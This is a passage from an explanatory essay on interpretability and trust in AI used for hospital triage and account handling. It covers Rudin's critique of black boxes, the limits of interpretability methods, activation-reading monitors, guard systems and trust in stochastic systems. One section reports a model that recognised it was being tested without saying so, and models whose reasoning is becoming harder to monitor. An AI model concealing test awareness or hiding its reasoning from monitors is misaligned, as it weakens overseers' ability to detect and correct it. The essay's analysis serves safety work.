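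Rudin's main objection is that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it could replace it. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users can't tell which. An explanation may also give the right output for the wrong reason. For example, a program that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record doesn't use race directly. But age and criminal record are correlated with race in American data, so a second model could mimic the program fairly well with a rule based on race, which would give a defendant a false account of the decision.

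The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information per person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin reports that a model with three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes is just as accurate. A judge can check three rules by hand and see what they leave out, whereas many judges may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime.

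Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data that come as meaningful categories. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The researchers gained more from interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data. Rudin conceded that some high-stakes decisions might need a complete black box, but had not come across such a case.

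The critique applies to some but not all of the newer methods for looking inside a model. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations only approximately, so its features may leave out something the model uses. Activation patching works on the original model rather than an imitation, so its effect on the output is real, though a researcher can still misinterpret the result.

Rudin's proposal is difficult to apply to language. Interpretable models do best with data that already have meaningful features. A list of rules can handle age and past crimes, but it can't process a patient's message such as "my chest feels tight and my arm has gone funny", because the message doesn't arrive with those features.

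The hospital could get part of the benefit by splitting the task. A language model would fill in a form (chest pain: yes, started: this morning, age: 61), and a short list of rules would turn the form into "urgent", "soon" or "routine". The patient could correct the form before sending it, and a doctor could inspect the rules. The language model might still overlook a symptom, but checking the form for omissions is much easier than checking a judgement of urgency. The same split would suit job applications with clear requirements, but it would work less well for a customer's open-ended complaint about their account, because nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter.

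Other researchers have tried to make neural networks easier to follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, covers several such designs. In weight-sparse training, most of the model's parameters are zero, so each part connects to only a few others and researchers have fewer paths to trace. This is expensive for large models because graphics processors are most efficient when few numbers are zero. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks learn a curve for each connection, which a person can plot and inspect, but a network with millions of these curves can still be hard to understand. These designs reduce the problem, but they don't produce a model for language tasks that is as simple as Rudin's three rules.

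### Testing the interpretability methods

Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire makes the most optimistic recent claim about existing models. Based on preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function and another 7% or so have two related functions. Researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Many neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things turned out to respond to a common theme. For example, a famous neuron in an image model, which researchers had described as responding to both cats and cars, detects V-shapes.

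Cammarata also argues that mapping a whole network may be easier than finding one concept in it, because each part that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can do. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important advance but doubts that interpretability is close to being solved. Researchers can know a neuron's main function without knowing what the model will output. In a model with more than a million neurons, even 2% is tens of thousands, and a dangerous error could depend on them or on the weaker activity of neurons that researchers think they understand.

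One general check on whether an interpretation deserves confidence is to replace the model's trained parameters with random numbers and run the interpretability method again. The random model has learned nothing, so if the explanation looks the same as before, it can't reflect what the original model learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran this check on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier, and found that some methods' maps hardly changed. Rudin describes a similar failure, in which a picture's map for the label "husky" looked almost the same as its map for "flute".

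Another check is to repeat the analysis. Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, and a different start can produce different features. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's known failures. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an introduction for general readers, describes teams that mapped the same model and got different results. Instability doesn't prove that either set of features is false, since both may be useful. But it is a serious problem for an auditor who wants to report that a triage model has no feature for something like a patient's poverty, because a second autoencoder might find one.

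A circuit may be an incomplete account of a model. Suppose researchers find a circuit that reproduces 90% of the triage model's decisions. If the model makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 messages, all of those errors could be in the other 10%. Rudin's point about explanations that agree with a model 90% of the time therefore applies to circuits too. The hospital wanted more than tests because of rare failures, and agreement on ordinary cases is weak evidence about those.

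Researchers can also compare a method with a simpler one. According to Astral Codex Ten, attempts to use sparse autoencoders for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. The study of spoken language tests found the same for measuring bias. A method that does no better than a simpler one can still be useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. But if an ordinary probe flags wrong answers just as well, the hospital has little reason to pay for the autoencoder.

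Error probes miss many falsehoods that a model has learned as fact, and most circuits explain only a single token. Removing a direction or a group of neurons to reduce one bias can damage the model's knowledge or make another bias worse. Barez and colleagues doubt whether current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss, and they list false confidence from partial understanding as one of the field's risks.

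### What two leading research teams now aim for

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from trying to understand models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had shifted its main goal from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team used to aim for a full account of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text have proved more practical, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them in production. The team does not yet consider these tools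 reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Lindsey also explains why developers need such tools more than before. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a model's reasoning stays in its activations, reading its text will reveal less.

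*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these tools, which starts with two copies of the model under study. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to carry information about the original activations.

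Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool to find cases where the model recognised that it was being tested but did not say so in its output. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. The tool also helped automated auditors investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave.

The training does not directly reward a description for being true or complete. Suppose the patient's sex accounts for 0.1% of the variation in a triage model's activations. A description that omits sex can still be enough to rebuild the activations almost perfectly, yet sex may decide between "urgent" and "soon" when the two are nearly tied. A description can also include a false detail if the second copy has learned to use it. There is therefore good reason to investigate when a description is worrying, but a reassuring description is only weak evidence that the model is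 safe.

The teams' decisions reflect what the researchers expect to be useful soon. They don't prove that a full account is impossible, and Cammarata's results suggest otherwise. But a hospital can't base a safety claim on an account that doesn't exist yet, so the premise about present methods is false for any use that needs a very low failure rate.

### Safeguards around a model nobody fully understands

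Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the AI as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can check. In triage, an ordinary program could send every message that mentions chest pain to a nurse, whatever the model's output. If the model misses 1 in 1,000 urgent patients and the program misses 1 in 100, together they will miss about 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent. But the same wording, such as "pressure under my ribs", may cause both to miss a patient, so the real rate could be much higher.

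An agent that handles customer accounts is easier to restrict, because its actions pass through other software. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but giving it no more authority than an untrusted program. A company could set a refund limit that the agent cannot change, and require a person to approve account closures. These controls would not stop the agent from giving customers false information. Pan and colleagues cite Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a passenger inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

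Simple guards work poorly when the danger lies in the meaning of a text or an image. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car may itself need AI to recognise other vehicles. They suggest using several different guards, so one can catch what another misses. A hospital could use an error probe as one of these guards. The probe wouldn't have to establish a bound by itself, but the hospital would have to measure how often the probe and the other guards miss the same patients.

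### Trusting a system that varies

A system that rarely fails may still not be trustworthy if it treats the same patient differently from one run to the next. *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems* (Chien and Danks, 2025) defines trust as making oneself vulnerable to another party because of a justified expectation that it will support one's values. Variation makes that expectation harder to justify. If a model behaves unusually once in 10,000 outputs, a user may see nothing wrong for years. A friend's good experience is also weaker evidence, because the model may act differently for the next person.

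Chien and Danks reject two common remedies. The first is to make the system give the same answer every time, but a fixed answer may look more certain than it is, and variety can be valuable. The second is to let users control the amount of randomness, but a single control would treat harmless and harmful variation alike, and a separate control for each kind of variation would overwhelm users.

They propose counting only variation that matters to the user's values or that the user doesn't know about. A patient who wants a call this afternoon may not care whether it comes at two or three, but will care whether the answer is "urgent" or "soon". By this definition, a system can be stochastic for its user even if it makes no random draws. Their example is a sandwich-making robot that stops working in hot weather, which seems random to an owner who doesn't know about the limit. A triage answer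 that depends on how busy the server is would be stochastic for the same reason.

People also behave differently in the same situation. A doctor may send a patient to hospital on Monday and advise a similar patient on Friday to wait, yet patients still trust doctors. Variation therefore need not rule out trust, and Chien and Danks don't claim that it does. They note that we often trust professionals because of their role, and that most roles carry an expectation of consistency, such as giving the best treatment for a condition. Unexplained variation therefore counts against a doctor too. Doctors can also lose their licence, whereas the roles and standards that could support trust in AI systems often don't exist yet.

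Chien and Danks consider a system trustworthy for a task if its values match the user's, even if its outputs vary. A system's values, in their sense, are the priorities that its developers' choices have built into it. Outputs are only a noisy sign of these values, so they propose examining the system's internals and modelling its values directly. The hospital, for example, would have to find out how much weight its model gives to avoiding a missed emergency compared with avoiding an unnecessary call. It could estimate this from the model's answers to many borderline messages, but confirming the estimate from the model's internals would require the same interpretability methods that can't yet fully explain the model.
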